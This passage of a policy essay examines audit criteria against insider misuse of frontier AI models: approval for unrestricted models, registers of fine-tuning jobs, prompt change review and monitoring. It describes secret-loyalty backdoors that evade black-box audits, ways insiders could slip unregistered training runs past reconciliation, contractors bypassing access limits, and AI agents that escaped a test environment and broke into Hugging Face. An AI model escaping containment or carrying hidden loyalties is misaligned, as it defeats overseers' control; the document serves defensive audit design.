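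Under the indicators for opportunity, a developer would report roughly how many employees and contractors can use its internal models, how many can fine-tune them, and how many can access the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. It would separately report how many people have access to versions with reduced safety filters. It would also state whether it logs all interactions with internal models, whether it analyses the logs for unusual patterns, and whether sensitive operations need authorisation from several people.

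An auditor could verify most of this but could not pass or fail a company on it. If a developer reports that 40 people have access to its unrestricted model, the auditor can check that figure against the account lists. Whether 40 is too many depends on the size of the company and what those people do, and the guide sets no limit. A lower number is not always better, because a list of only five executives would still be the concentration of access that worries Forethought.

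The guide also lets a company leave items out of a report, though the company should explain why. This flexibility makes sense for a regulator reading a safety case, who can weigh strong evidence in one place against weak evidence in another. But two auditors weighing the same evidence could easily reach different conclusions.

Turning an indicator into a criterion means adding the missing requirement. The right-hand column below gives examples of such additions, which do not come from the guide.

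| Indicator in the guide | What an auditor could verify now | What a criterion would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people at each level of access | Whether the figure matches the account lists | Which roles may have each level, and for how long |
| Number of people with access to unrestricted models | The same, for those models | Who must approve access, and that nobody approves their own |
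| Whether the company logs all interactions | Whether the logs match the servers' record of when the models ran | That the answer must be yes, and how soon the company must explain a gap |
| Authorisation by several people for sensitive operations | Whether the mechanism exists | Which operations need it, and how independent the approvers must be |

Even without these additions, the indicators would be useful. Regulators could compare companies, and could question a company whose number of authorised users had doubled since the last quarter. If several developers reported the same figures for a year or two, anyone writing criteria would also have a better idea of what was achievable. But Delaney and colleagues write that reporting does not replace safeguards, and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive.

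### Audit procedures that could be borrowed

Control catalogues are closer to an auditor's ordinary work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes one called the AI Controls Matrix. In June 2026 it added instructions for auditing companies that train models, the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. Each entry describes a control in a sentence or two, then lists steps for the auditor.

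The most useful entry for insider misuse is AIS-04, on secure development. It requires the auditor to obtain a complete inventory of the models that the company developed or modified during the period, check it against training job logs and other records, and confirm that it includes fine-tuned models. The SOC 2 auditor in the earlier example took the same precaution with new accounts. Suppose the inventory listed 60 models and the training logs showed 64. The auditor would ask about the other four, one of which might be a copy that somebody had altered without telling anyone.

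The next steps in AIS-04 are less helpful. The auditor takes a sample of models and checks that each went through security, privacy and bias testing before release, which would miss a copy that a researcher fine-tunes for her own use and never releases. The steps also do not cover who approved a training run or whether the run removed a model's refusals. An auditor could reuse AIS-04's method for checking the inventory but would need different questions about each model on it.

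Some other entries overlap with controls on insiders:

- AIS-01 has the auditor check that the company collects logs of all activity on its programming interfaces and reviews them "regularly". This could cover staff who reach an internal model through such an interface, though "regularly" leaves the interval open.
- AIS-04 also covers whether the company signs its weights digitally before deployment. A signature no longer matches if someone changes the file, so it would help to reveal a swapped or altered model.
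- AIS-08 includes authorisation for access to models and protection against model theft.
- A&A-02 has the auditor obtain any existing SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 reports and confirm that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

The last of these is valuable because an auditor who followed it would notice if a SOC 2 report left out the training environment.

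ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is one for managing AI. Both cover how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance, and independent bodies can certify compliance. A reader can learn little about insider misuse from a certificate without also knowing which parts of the company it covers, which controls the company selected, and whether any of those controls apply to staff who use an unrestricted model.

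The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to apply professional judgment and adapt the procedures as technology and regulation change. This is sensible in a young field, but it means two firms using the same guidelines may test different things.

### What developers commit to

State laws make the developer's framework the benchmark, so its exact wording matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary required by the EU Code. Its table of security measures has a row for insider threats. OpenAI screens and trains its employees and contractors, monitors for anomalous internal activity, and runs models in isolated environments with outward connections restricted by default.

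Another row, on the weights of unreleased models, is more promising for an auditor. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, and gives "multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging" as examples. An auditor with a list of everyone who accessed the weights in the past six months could look for the approvals for each person's access.

OpenAI's framework gives these only as examples. OpenAI does not commit to multi-party approval for every kind of access to the weights, and does not state how many people must approve or whether one of them may report to the person requesting access. For access to unreleased models through an interface, OpenAI limits use to authorised personnel and reviews the access controls regularly, but says only that granting access "may be monitored and logged", so an auditor could not call a missing log of who granted access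 a deviation. The framework does not mention unrestricted versions of models.

Its scope is also narrow for insiders. OpenAI applies its process for assessing and reducing risk to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for risks that arise when oversight mechanisms are circumvented. The requirement in SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from internal use generally, of which a model circumventing oversight is one example. OpenAI's wording could include a person who gets round the controls, but it does not obviously include an authorised employee who misuses a model without circumventing anything. The security measures still apply to that employee, but the formal assessment of whether risks are acceptable may not.

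For assurance, OpenAI relies on penetration tests and similar exercises, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. These can provide good evidence about its systems' security, but the framework does not state whether the SOC 2 audits cover staff use of unreleased models.

OpenAI can also change the framework. Executives, among others, may propose updates, the legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to a board committee. SB 53 requires the company to publish and justify such changes within 30 days. An auditor covering a full year might therefore have to test January's controls against one version and November's against another, and should look closely at any promise OpenAI removed in between.

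Delaney and colleagues also cite passages on internal risks from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, but these are mainly about models. Anthropic's February 2026 version has a threshold for models with opportunities for "high-stakes sabotage". Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has example measures for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. The passage they quote on people comes from OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which states that safeguards should be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". An auditor could not use any of these passages to decide whether a particular control on staff was good enough.

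### Coverage of the four control objectives

The table compares these documents with the four control objectives. "Testable" means two auditors with the same records could reach the same finding from the document's wording. "Mentioned" means the document refers to the subject but is not that precise. The EU duty to protect against insider threats applies to all four objectives, so it has no row.

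| Source | Approval by a second person for unrestricted models | A record of fine-tuning and other changes | Logged and reviewed internal use | No one person can copy or replace the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties in California, New York and Illinois | Absent | Mentioned: unauthorised modification of unreleased weights | Mentioned: catastrophic risk from internal use | Mentioned: unauthorised transfer by internal parties |
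| Delaney and colleagues | Mentioned: number of people with access, approval mechanisms | Mentioned: who can fine-tune, prevention of unauthorised modification | Mentioned: whether the company logs all interactions | Mentioned: who can reach the weights, authorisation by several people |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Mentioned: authorisation for access to models | Testable in part: inventory of models against training logs | Mentioned: interface logs, reviewed "regularly" | Mentioned: signed weights, protection against theft |
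| OpenAI | Mentioned: authorised personnel only, for unreleased models | Absent | Mentioned: monitoring for anomalous activity | Mentioned: multi-party approval, as an example |

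## Approval by more than one person for unrestricted model access

None of the laws, standards and company frameworks above requires a second person's approval before an insider uses an unrestricted model. A criterion that required it would have to allow legitimate work, because developers have good reasons to make these models and quite a few people need them.

### Who uses unrestricted models

Testers use helpful-only models mainly to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse, since someone may later find a way around the refusals. Delaney and colleagues note that, besides running its virology trial, Anthropic tested helpful-only variants of Claude Mythos Preview on influence operations and on evading safeguards.

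Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can use unrestricted models to test one safeguard at a time. Without the model's own refusals, they can see whether a separate filter catches dangerous answers. The people who build those filters may also need unrestricted models to produce training examples of dangerous answers, which ordinary models usually refuse to write.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, lists other risky model versions a developer may keep. Researchers fine-tune some versions to bring out as much dangerous capability as possible. They train others, called model organisms, to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. In 2026 OpenAI also began offering more permissive models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, to vetted cyber defenders.

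Some users of unrestricted models work outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that were deliberately run without cyber safeguards in an outside firm's test environment and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. It suggests technical limits, non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement, but adds that developers may lack staff with experience running such safeguards.

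Most engineers and salespeople can do their jobs with the ordinary model. The chief executive, who can read the test results without running the tests, probably can too.

### Three ways to restrict access

Besides logged interfaces and permission from several people, Forethought gives a more basic option: a developer could avoid training these models at all.

A developer that never trains an unrestricted model doesn't have to guard one, but its testers lose their best measure of raw capability. Staff who can fine-tune an ordinary model may also be able to remove its refusals anyway. A more practical option is to make unrestricted models only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

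A logged interface leaves evidence of misuse, but a reviewer may not read the log until after an attack, so a developer also needs to require approval before granting access. Because approval does not control what people do once they have access, an auditor needs a separate criterion for the review of what approved users do.

### From request to expiry

The virology researcher from the earlier example writes a request that states her purpose, the model version she needs, where it will run and for how long. Someone outside her project who knows enough about the work to judge it then asks whether the purpose requires an unrestricted model or whether narrower access would be enough.

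Narrower access could make misuse much harder. Anthropic refers in one case to models without cyber safeguards and in another to a model without biological filters, which suggests that a developer can switch off some safeguards and keep others. If the researcher had a version that answered questions about viruses but still refused to help with hacking, planning her cyberattack would be much harder. The approver could impose this limit without suspecting her of anything.

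Access starts after the approval and stops automatically on a fixed date. Automatic expiry is safer than relying on a manager to remember that a project has ended. Every few months, someone reviews the full list of access grants for patterns that single requests do not show, such as a grant that the same person has renewed six times or a model version that nobody has used since spring.

The approver has only the stated purpose to go on, so a good lie may well succeed.

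### Two-person rules in other fields

Hospitals that require two signatures for morphine use the same principle. The US armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Someone approving model access who cannot tell a virology test from a weapons project would not meet that standard. The rule binds the crews but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent. Forethought worries about a similar lack of control over leaders at AI companies.

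The internet's domain name system depends on a master cryptographic key. Its keepers can use the key only if at least three of the seven people designated for the site take part. The equipment enforces this rule, so a senior person cannot order a junior one to skip it.

Some AI developers already do something similar. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses published documents to describe a typical frontier developer's controls, which include "multi-party access for the most sensitive assets". It is unclear whether those assets include unrestricted models. The paper's most detailed sources are two reports in which Anthropic claims protection against unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones.

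### A draft criterion

The following draft is an illustration, and its time limits are arbitrary.

> A model version is unrestricted if the company has removed or switched off any refusal or filter that it applies, or would apply, to customers. Throughout the period, nobody could use an unrestricted model without a current grant. Each grant named every user, the version, the purpose and the systems the model could reach, and it ended automatically within 30 days. A second person with no part in the project approved each grant before it took effect. The access system picked this person at random from a list of trained approvers, excluding anyone whose job or pay the requester could influence. A requester could not take a refused request to a different approver. These rules covered executives, system administrators, contractors and outside evaluators. Any change to the access system or the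 list of approvers needed a second person's approval on the same terms. In an emergency, an on-call approver could decide immediately, and the grant ended within 24 hours.

If the chief executive requests unrestricted access, an outside body or an independent director whom the chief executive cannot remove would have to decide on the request. This would be slow, but few such requests should arise.

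Administrators of the access system may not need approval, because they can add themselves to the list of users or switch the check off for an hour. The draft therefore treats changes to the access system like requests for access. Ideally, the software would reject any change until a second administrator confirmed it.

The draft requires a second approver even in an emergency, and uses an on-call rota to speed up the decision. Many organisations instead let one person gain emergency access alone and review the decision afterwards. That makes sense on a hospital ward at night, where a patient may suffer while a nurse looks for a colleague. It is harder to justify for unrestricted model access, because emergencies that require it within minutes must be rare, and a malicious insider would have an obvious excuse for bypassing the second approver.

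An auditor could test the draft with four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor would do | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of grants | Compare it with the servers' records of everyone who used an unrestricted version | 63 people used one, but only 61 had grants |
| Approvers' identities | Check each approver against the reporting lines on that date and the record of random selection | A manager's own subordinate approved her request |
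| Expiry records | Compare each grant's end date with the user's last successful session | A session took place three days after the grant ended |
| Technical check | Try to open the model with no grant, with an expired grant and with a contractor's ordinary credentials | Any of these attempts succeeds |

The comparison with server records works only if the auditor knows which versions exist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers keep an inventory of all internal models, and cites Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as a public example. But that report groups models by name, so internal variants of Claude Opus 4.6 seem to come under the same heading as the public version. An auditor would need each variant listed separately.

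For a Type II examination, the auditor would repeat the technical check during the period and read the history of changes to the access system. Forethought also recommends that a designated team try to gain unauthorised access to unrestricted models under realistic conditions. An auditor could use that team's results, provided the team did not report to whoever ran the controls.

### Why requesters should not choose their approver

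Suppose a company has 40 approvers, and each has an independent 1% chance of being someone who would wrongly consent to a particular harmful request, perhaps because they are careless or a friend of the requester. The chance that all 40 would refuse is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so a requester who can choose his approver has about a 33% chance of finding one who would consent. If the system picks one approver at random, his chance is 1%.

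Adding approvers does not solve this if the requester still chooses them. A requester who picks two approvers succeeds if at least two of the 40 people would consent, and the chance of that is about 6%. That is still six times the chance with a single approver picked at random. With two approvers picked at random, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume that the requester knows who would consent, or can sound out colleagues without anyone reporting him. Otherwise, choosing his own approver helps him less. The figures also assume that he gets one attempt. If he could resubmit a refused request and draw a new approver each time, five attempts would give him nearly a 5% chance of success, so the draft forbids this.

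The most doubtful assumption is that approvers act independently of one another. Pressure from a chief executive would affect all 40 at once. If each had a 50% chance of giving in, random selection would still give the chief executive a 50% chance of approval. When an executive requests access, having an approver who does not depend on that executive matters much more than choosing the approver at random.

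### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A few members of a private online group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly used this member's credentials, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group used the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor.

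Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 seems to describe the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They then used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. This roughly matches the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story on 21 April. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights. Zvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low.

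The incident is relevant to the draft's requirement that nobody can use an unrestricted model without a current grant, and to its inclusion of contractors. On Anthropic's account, the contractors bypassed the limits on their access, so no approver made a mistake. An auditor who only sampled approvals could have found no problems. Comparing the servers' records with the list of grants should have revealed the extra users, and testing the system with a contractor's ordinary credentials might have found the flaw before the contractors did.

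The Next Web also describes a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models without the biological filters through its human feedback platforms, which collect conversations for training models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched the filters off. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them poorly. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but its February risk report had not considered the platforms a source of risk.

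These models lacked a filter, and they may never have appeared on any list of helpful-only versions. The draft covers them because it defines an unrestricted model by the safeguards it lacks, whatever the company calls it. Under the draft, the company would also have had to decide whether 50,000 people needed that access. They almost certainly did not, and restoring the filters would have been far easier than approving 50,000 requests.

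### Research delays and routine consent

Researchers might object that approvals will slow them down. This concern is serious because much of the work that needs unrestricted models is safety research, and a team that waits two days for approval before every session will run fewer tests.

Approving whole projects in advance would remove most of the delay. If 12 researchers each needed 20 sessions over four weeks, approving every session separately would take 240 decisions. One grant could cover the whole project if it named the researchers, the model version and the tests. But project descriptions could become vague, and a grant for "safety research" would permit almost anything. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the stated purposes as well as check that enough people signed each grant.

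The company could also sort requests into tiers by risk. A colleague from another team might give same-day approval for access to an old model with one filter missing. For the newest model with no safeguards, the company might require two approvers, one of them from outside the department. Tiers would give researchers a reason to describe their requests as low-risk, so the auditor would need to check that the company had put each request in the right tier.

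Keeping delays short also makes the control more secure. Forethought argues that companies are more likely to adopt efficient measures and to keep them when under pressure. A chief executive could abolish approvals more easily if researchers already disliked them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly warns that proposals that ignore the drawbacks of security measures will lead to inaction, and recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work. The company could also publish the median time from request to decision, so that supporters and critics of the approvals could use the same figure when discussing delays.

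The other common objection is that approval becomes routine. An approver who sees 30 similar requests a week, nearly all of them legitimate, may stop reading them. I think this is the stronger objection, because the records would still show every required approval.

Test requests would be more informative than the approval rate, which may be high because people seldom ask for access they expect to be refused. Without warning the approvers, security staff could submit requests whose stated purpose plainly does not need an unrestricted model, and count how many are approved. If approvers granted 10 out of 20, the control would be weak even if every required signature had been collected. If they granted none, that would be encouraging but far from proof that the control works, since approvers who wrongly grant a tenth of such requests would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all 20.

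Even a careless approval has some value, because the requester has to state a purpose in writing and at least one other person knows about the access. Reviewers can later compare the sessions with the stated purpose. This might deter an opportunist, but it would do little against two colluding insiders if one of them could arrange to be the approver.

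## Limits on unlogged fine-tuning and other model changes

Approval rules for unrestricted models do not prevent staff from making their own. If an approver turns down the virology researcher, but her job lets her fine-tune the ordinary model, she may be able to remove its refusals herself. She would then have an unrestricted model that the developer has not listed. A developer therefore also needs to record the changes staff make to its models, including those that look routine.

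### What fine-tuning can do to a model

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) found that a little fine-tuning could remove most of a model's refusals and that even harmless training data could weaken them.

Later work has studied changes that are harder to notice. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a secret loyalty into three small open models, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. The models learned to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already leaned that way. With such users, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations at all three sizes. When the conversation was about a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations. On ordinary requests, the models behaved much like the originals.

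Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models as an outside auditor might, without examining their internals. None of their five fixed techniques found the loyalty, even when the questioner knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When the questioner knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Without the name, an automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals.

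Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones in three different proportions, randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture, and had another AI model rate how concerning each conversation was. The second column below is estimated from the first.

| Harmful share of the training data | Harmful conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations with the top rating | Harmful ones among those |
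|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The check probably missed half or more of the harmful conversations, but a single hit is enough to start an investigation. It also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample. At that rate, a dataset of 60,000 conversations would produce about 1,200 false alarms that someone would have to review. The samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might write data that passes such a check. They also did not test methods that examine a model's internals, which may do better than questioning it. Nobody can check training data that the company did not keep, which is a good reason to require a record of it.

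A company cannot count on later training to remove hidden behaviours from an altered model. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier experiments in which such behaviours survived safety training.

Forethought considers defence against misuse through fine-tuning an unsolved problem. The control described here would make misuse easier to discover and trace, but it would not be a robust defence.

### From registration to output

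Suppose an engineer wants to fine-tune the newest model to summarise bug reports. Before the job starts, she registers her name, the purpose, the base model, the training data and where the output will go. The job system can fill in most of this from her settings. It should also store the data, or at least a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if the data change), so that the record does not depend on her description.

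The fine-tuning job runs only on computers the company manages, where the job scheduler rejects anything unregistered. If an employee could use a rented server instead, registration would in effect be voluntary.

A modified model should inherit the access limits of its base model. If 300 people may use the base model, only those people may use the new version, so nobody can escape a restriction by making a slightly different copy. Because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, the company should also assume that the new version will refuse nothing until tests show that its refusals still work.

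Linking every output to its base model produces a lineage record, a family tree of models. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models change quickly through short-lived variants, and that changes too small to matter individually can add up to a much riskier system. With the lineage record, a reviewer can see that the bug-report model is the sixth version in a line and look at all six changes together. If someone finds a secret loyalty in one model, the reviewer can also use the record to identify which descendants to check.

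The lineage record should include any model that generated training data for another. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which one model passed traits to a second through data that looked innocuous. A record of base models alone would not show that connection.

Some fine-tuning jobs need a second person's review before they start, on the same terms as a request for unrestricted access. Candidates include jobs meant to weaken refusals, jobs whose output many staff will use, and jobs that will help train the next model, since Forethought fears that a loyalty could pass from one model generation to the next. The reviewer would read a sample of the data as well as the stated purpose. Forethought would go further and have several people review all the code used to develop a model.

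### A draft criterion and its weak point

The following draft criterion for this control is an illustration, like the earlier ones. It deliberately uses 99%, the sort of figure a committee might choose.

> Throughout the period, nobody could train or fine-tune a frontier model except through a job registered in advance with its owner, purpose, base model, training data and output. Jobs ran only on company-managed hardware. The job system kept the training data and recorded which models had produced any of it, and nobody could alter these records. Each output model had at least the access limits of its base model, and the company treated it as an unrestricted model until tests showed otherwise. An independent second person approved every job meant to weaken refusals, or whose output would be widely used or would help train another model. These rules covered executives, administrators and contractors.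 Each month, someone who could not edit the register compared it with an independent record of computing use and matched at least 99% of that use to registered jobs.

An auditor could test most of this by sampling, for example, 50 registered jobs and checking that each has an owner, its stored data match the fingerprint, its output has the right access limits, and any necessary approval came before it started. She could also try to start an unregistered job and see whether the system stops it.

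Checking these records cannot show that the register is complete. All 50 could be perfect even if an administrator ran a 51st job that bypassed the register, and a larger sample would not help because it would still contain only registered jobs. The SOC 2 auditor in the earlier example avoided this problem by starting from the accounts instead of the approval tickets. The nearest equivalent here is to start from the models. The auditor picks files in the company's storage and asks for the job that produced each one, in line with the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, which suggest comparing inventories with training logs. This would catch an altered model kept in the usual place, but not one that its maker had already used and deleted.

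### Matching jobs to computing use

Fine-tuning uses accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, which are hard to use without leaving a trace elsewhere. A cloud provider bills for them by the hour, and in a company's own data centre, the team that runs the machines can measure how busy each one is. Reconciliation means comparing such a record with the register and explaining any differences.

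The two records must be independent. If the same administrators can edit both, or a chief executive can order them to, agreement between the records proves little. For this reason, a bill from an outside provider is better evidence than the company's own measurements.

Suppose the independent record shows 1,000,000 accelerator-hours in a month, of which 997,000 match registered jobs. The match rate is 99.7%, so the company comfortably meets the draft criterion. The other 3,000 hours may have innocent explanations, since jobs crash, engineers test repaired machines and clocks drift out of sync. But if a small fine-tuning run takes 50 accelerator-hours, the unmatched hours are enough for 60 such runs.

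A stricter percentage helps less than one might expect:

| Unexplained share of 1,000,000 hours | Hours | Room for 50-hour runs | Room for 5-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 60 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 1 | 10 |

To rule out even one 50-hour run, the company would have to explain more than 99.995% of its computing use, and ordinary measurement error could easily exceed the remainder. A fixed percentage also allows more hidden runs as the company's computing use grows. At 10,000,000 hours a month, leaving the same 0.3% unexplained would allow 600 such runs.

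The right size threshold for a "small run" is also uncertain. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a secret loyalty into a model, but a much simpler backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, took fewer than 1,000 examples. A threshold low enough to catch one kind of change may be far too high to catch another.

No percentage of total hours seems likely to be a meaningful limit. An absolute limit would at least be justified if it were set below the smallest run that the company's own tests show to be dangerous. The auditor should also look at how the unexplained hours are distributed. If the 3,000 hours consist of 36,000 five-minute gaps on different machines, a hidden run is less likely than if they include a dozen weekends on one group of machines. This is only a clue, because a run can stop and resume.

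Counting something other than hours may work better. A job has to load a model's weights before it can alter them. A 50-hour run is a tiny fraction of a million hours, but it still involves at least one loading of the weights, and there might be only 20,000 of those in a month. If 19,988 of them matched a registered job or an approved service, the company could investigate the other 12 one by one. The last sentence of the draft could then become:

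> Each month, a reviewer matched every loading of a frontier model's weights to a registered job or an approved service, and investigated every loading without a match, however short. The reviewer could not edit the record of loadings or the record of jobs and services.

An administrator who could suppress the record of loadings would defeat this test, so computing use would remain a useful second check.

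The 997,000 matched hours deserve as much scrutiny as the rest. If a tenth of them were used for something other than their registered purpose, those 99,700 hours would be enough for nearly 2,000 small runs. Someone could register a job as summarizing bug reports and then train on different data. Comparing fingerprints should reveal the swap, and an auditor can ask why a job took twice as long as similar ones. But if the registered data included harmful conversations from the start, the hours and fingerprints would match, and finding those conversations would depend on whoever reviewed the data.

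None of these records covers a copy of the weights on hardware outside the company. Only controls on copying can deal with that.

### Changes made without training

Staff can change how a model behaves without altering its weights, for example by editing its system prompt or filter settings. One such change, to a setting, left about 50,000 people with unfiltered Anthropic models. The register of fine-tuning jobs would not include it.

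xAI had two publicly known cases in the first half of 2025. In February, Grok temporarily refused to use sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, who said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users could read Grok's prompts at the time. Several of them pointed out the instruction, and xAI reversed it.

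The "white genocide" change followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not explain how the change got past its review process. The company announced three remedies, each of which an auditor could have tested:

| Remedy that xAI announced | What an auditor could have tested |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Whether the published history matches the prompts that the live servers used |
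| Add checks so that employees cannot change the prompt without review | Whether every change in the period has an earlier review by someone else, and whether an unreviewed change to a test copy goes through |
| Set up a monitoring team on duty around the clock | Whether the rota has gaps, and how long the team takes to notice a planted error |

If an auditor had run the second test in March, after the first incident, an unreviewed change might well have gone through, and xAI would have had two months' warning before the May incident.

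By July, xAI's published history of Grok's system prompts was incomplete. After Grok began posting antisemitic replies, xAI blamed lines in its instructions, including one telling it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the published history. He called the manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the public record should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

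xAI traced the July replies to a code update on the night of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That account does not describe an employee acting without permission, so July may not be a case of insider misuse at all. It is still a failure of completeness. Instructions reached the live chatbot and did not reach the public record, and an insider could exploit the same gap.

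xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists system prompts among the company's safeguards, because they instruct the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can edit them unreviewed can therefore weaken a safeguard. The framework also names insiders among the threats it addresses and cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Its section on security covers encrypted weights, access controls and monitoring for unauthorised transfer, but does not mention review of prompt changes. An auditor could probably test those under SOC 2 anyway, since Grok is a product for customers and CC8.1 requires a company to approve changes to its software.

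Neither SOC 2 nor the public is likely to help with a model that only staff use. Users discovered the February instruction because they could read it, and such access is unusual even for public products. In July 2025, Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their frontier systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

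Delaney and colleagues treat an updated system prompt as a minor change that does not by itself call for a new report to regulators. That seems right, since a regulator who received a report on every edit would soon stop reading them. Logging takes much less effort, so a company could record every change to a shared prompt or filter setting and require a second person's approval before the change takes effect. An automatic check could then compare the live settings with the approved ones every hour. Researchers who write prompts for their own sessions would not need approval, because the model's usage logs would record those prompts.

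### The cost to research and an exemption for small models

Registering fine-tuning jobs should not take long. In a hypothetical example, staff start 2,000 jobs a month and spend three minutes registering each one, which takes 100 hours. If 5% of the jobs also need a half-hour review, that adds 50 hours, and the total is roughly one employee's working month. A large developer could spare several times that much staff time.

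Waiting for approval is a more serious problem, especially for a researcher who tries ten small variations in an afternoon, each depending on the result of the last. As with access grants, one approval could cover the whole series, with limits on the base model, the data and the total hours. The system could then record each run automatically.

The company might also exempt small models, which account for many experiments and can do less harm. The exemption should depend on the model, not the length of the run, because exempting short runs would permit the 50-hour jobs that reconciliation struggles to find. A fixed size limit would become too permissive as small models improve. It might be better to exempt base models that are no more capable than those anybody can download, since an employee could do the same fine-tuning at home and the company's register would prevent very little.

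Even then, a small model can be dangerous because of the systems it is connected to. The smallest model in Lamerton and Roger's experiment picked up the secret loyalty as reliably as the largest. Such a model probably could not plan a sophisticated cyberattack, but a company might use it to write training data for a frontier model or to screen employees' conversations for misuse. The exemption should therefore end as soon as a small model's output is used to train, test or monitor a larger one.

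## Monitored use of models inside the company

Approval rules limit who can use an unrestricted model, and a register of training jobs shows who has altered one. The virology researcher from the earlier examples could comply with both controls and still use the model to plan a cyberattack. To detect this, the company has to record what she asked the model, flag her session, and have someone investigate it.

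### Coverage, integrity, detection and response

An auditor can do little with the claim "we monitor internal use". The claim becomes testable when a criterion divides it into four parts:

- Coverage: the share of use that the company logs.
- Integrity: who can delete or alter the logs.
- Detection: the share of known bad use that the monitoring flags.
- Response: who reviews the flags, how fast, and with what authority.

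Good results on one part of monitoring can hide bad results on another. If a company logs 90% of use, its monitor flags 80% of the misuse in the logs, and staff review half of the flags, the company catches about 36% of misuse (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). This estimate assumes that misuse is equally common in logged and unlogged sessions. But an insider who knows which tools the company does not log will use those, and the company will catch none of that misuse.

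### From Adler's argument to current practice

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) that developers largely failed to monitor their own use of AI, even though they were using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety tests. Adler worked from public materials and advised readers to assume that a company lacked full visibility unless it specifically said otherwise. He wanted companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. He expected that they would soon also need systems to intervene in the most urgent cases in real time.

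A company may monitor its staff without announcing it, so silence is weak evidence that it doesn't. But the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI test environment, partly supports Adler. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on those tests.

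OpenAI has since greatly expanded its monitoring. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in some training, partly to extend monitoring coverage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes several layers. Probes read the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines what the model did, automated investigators look into suspicious cases, and people respond.

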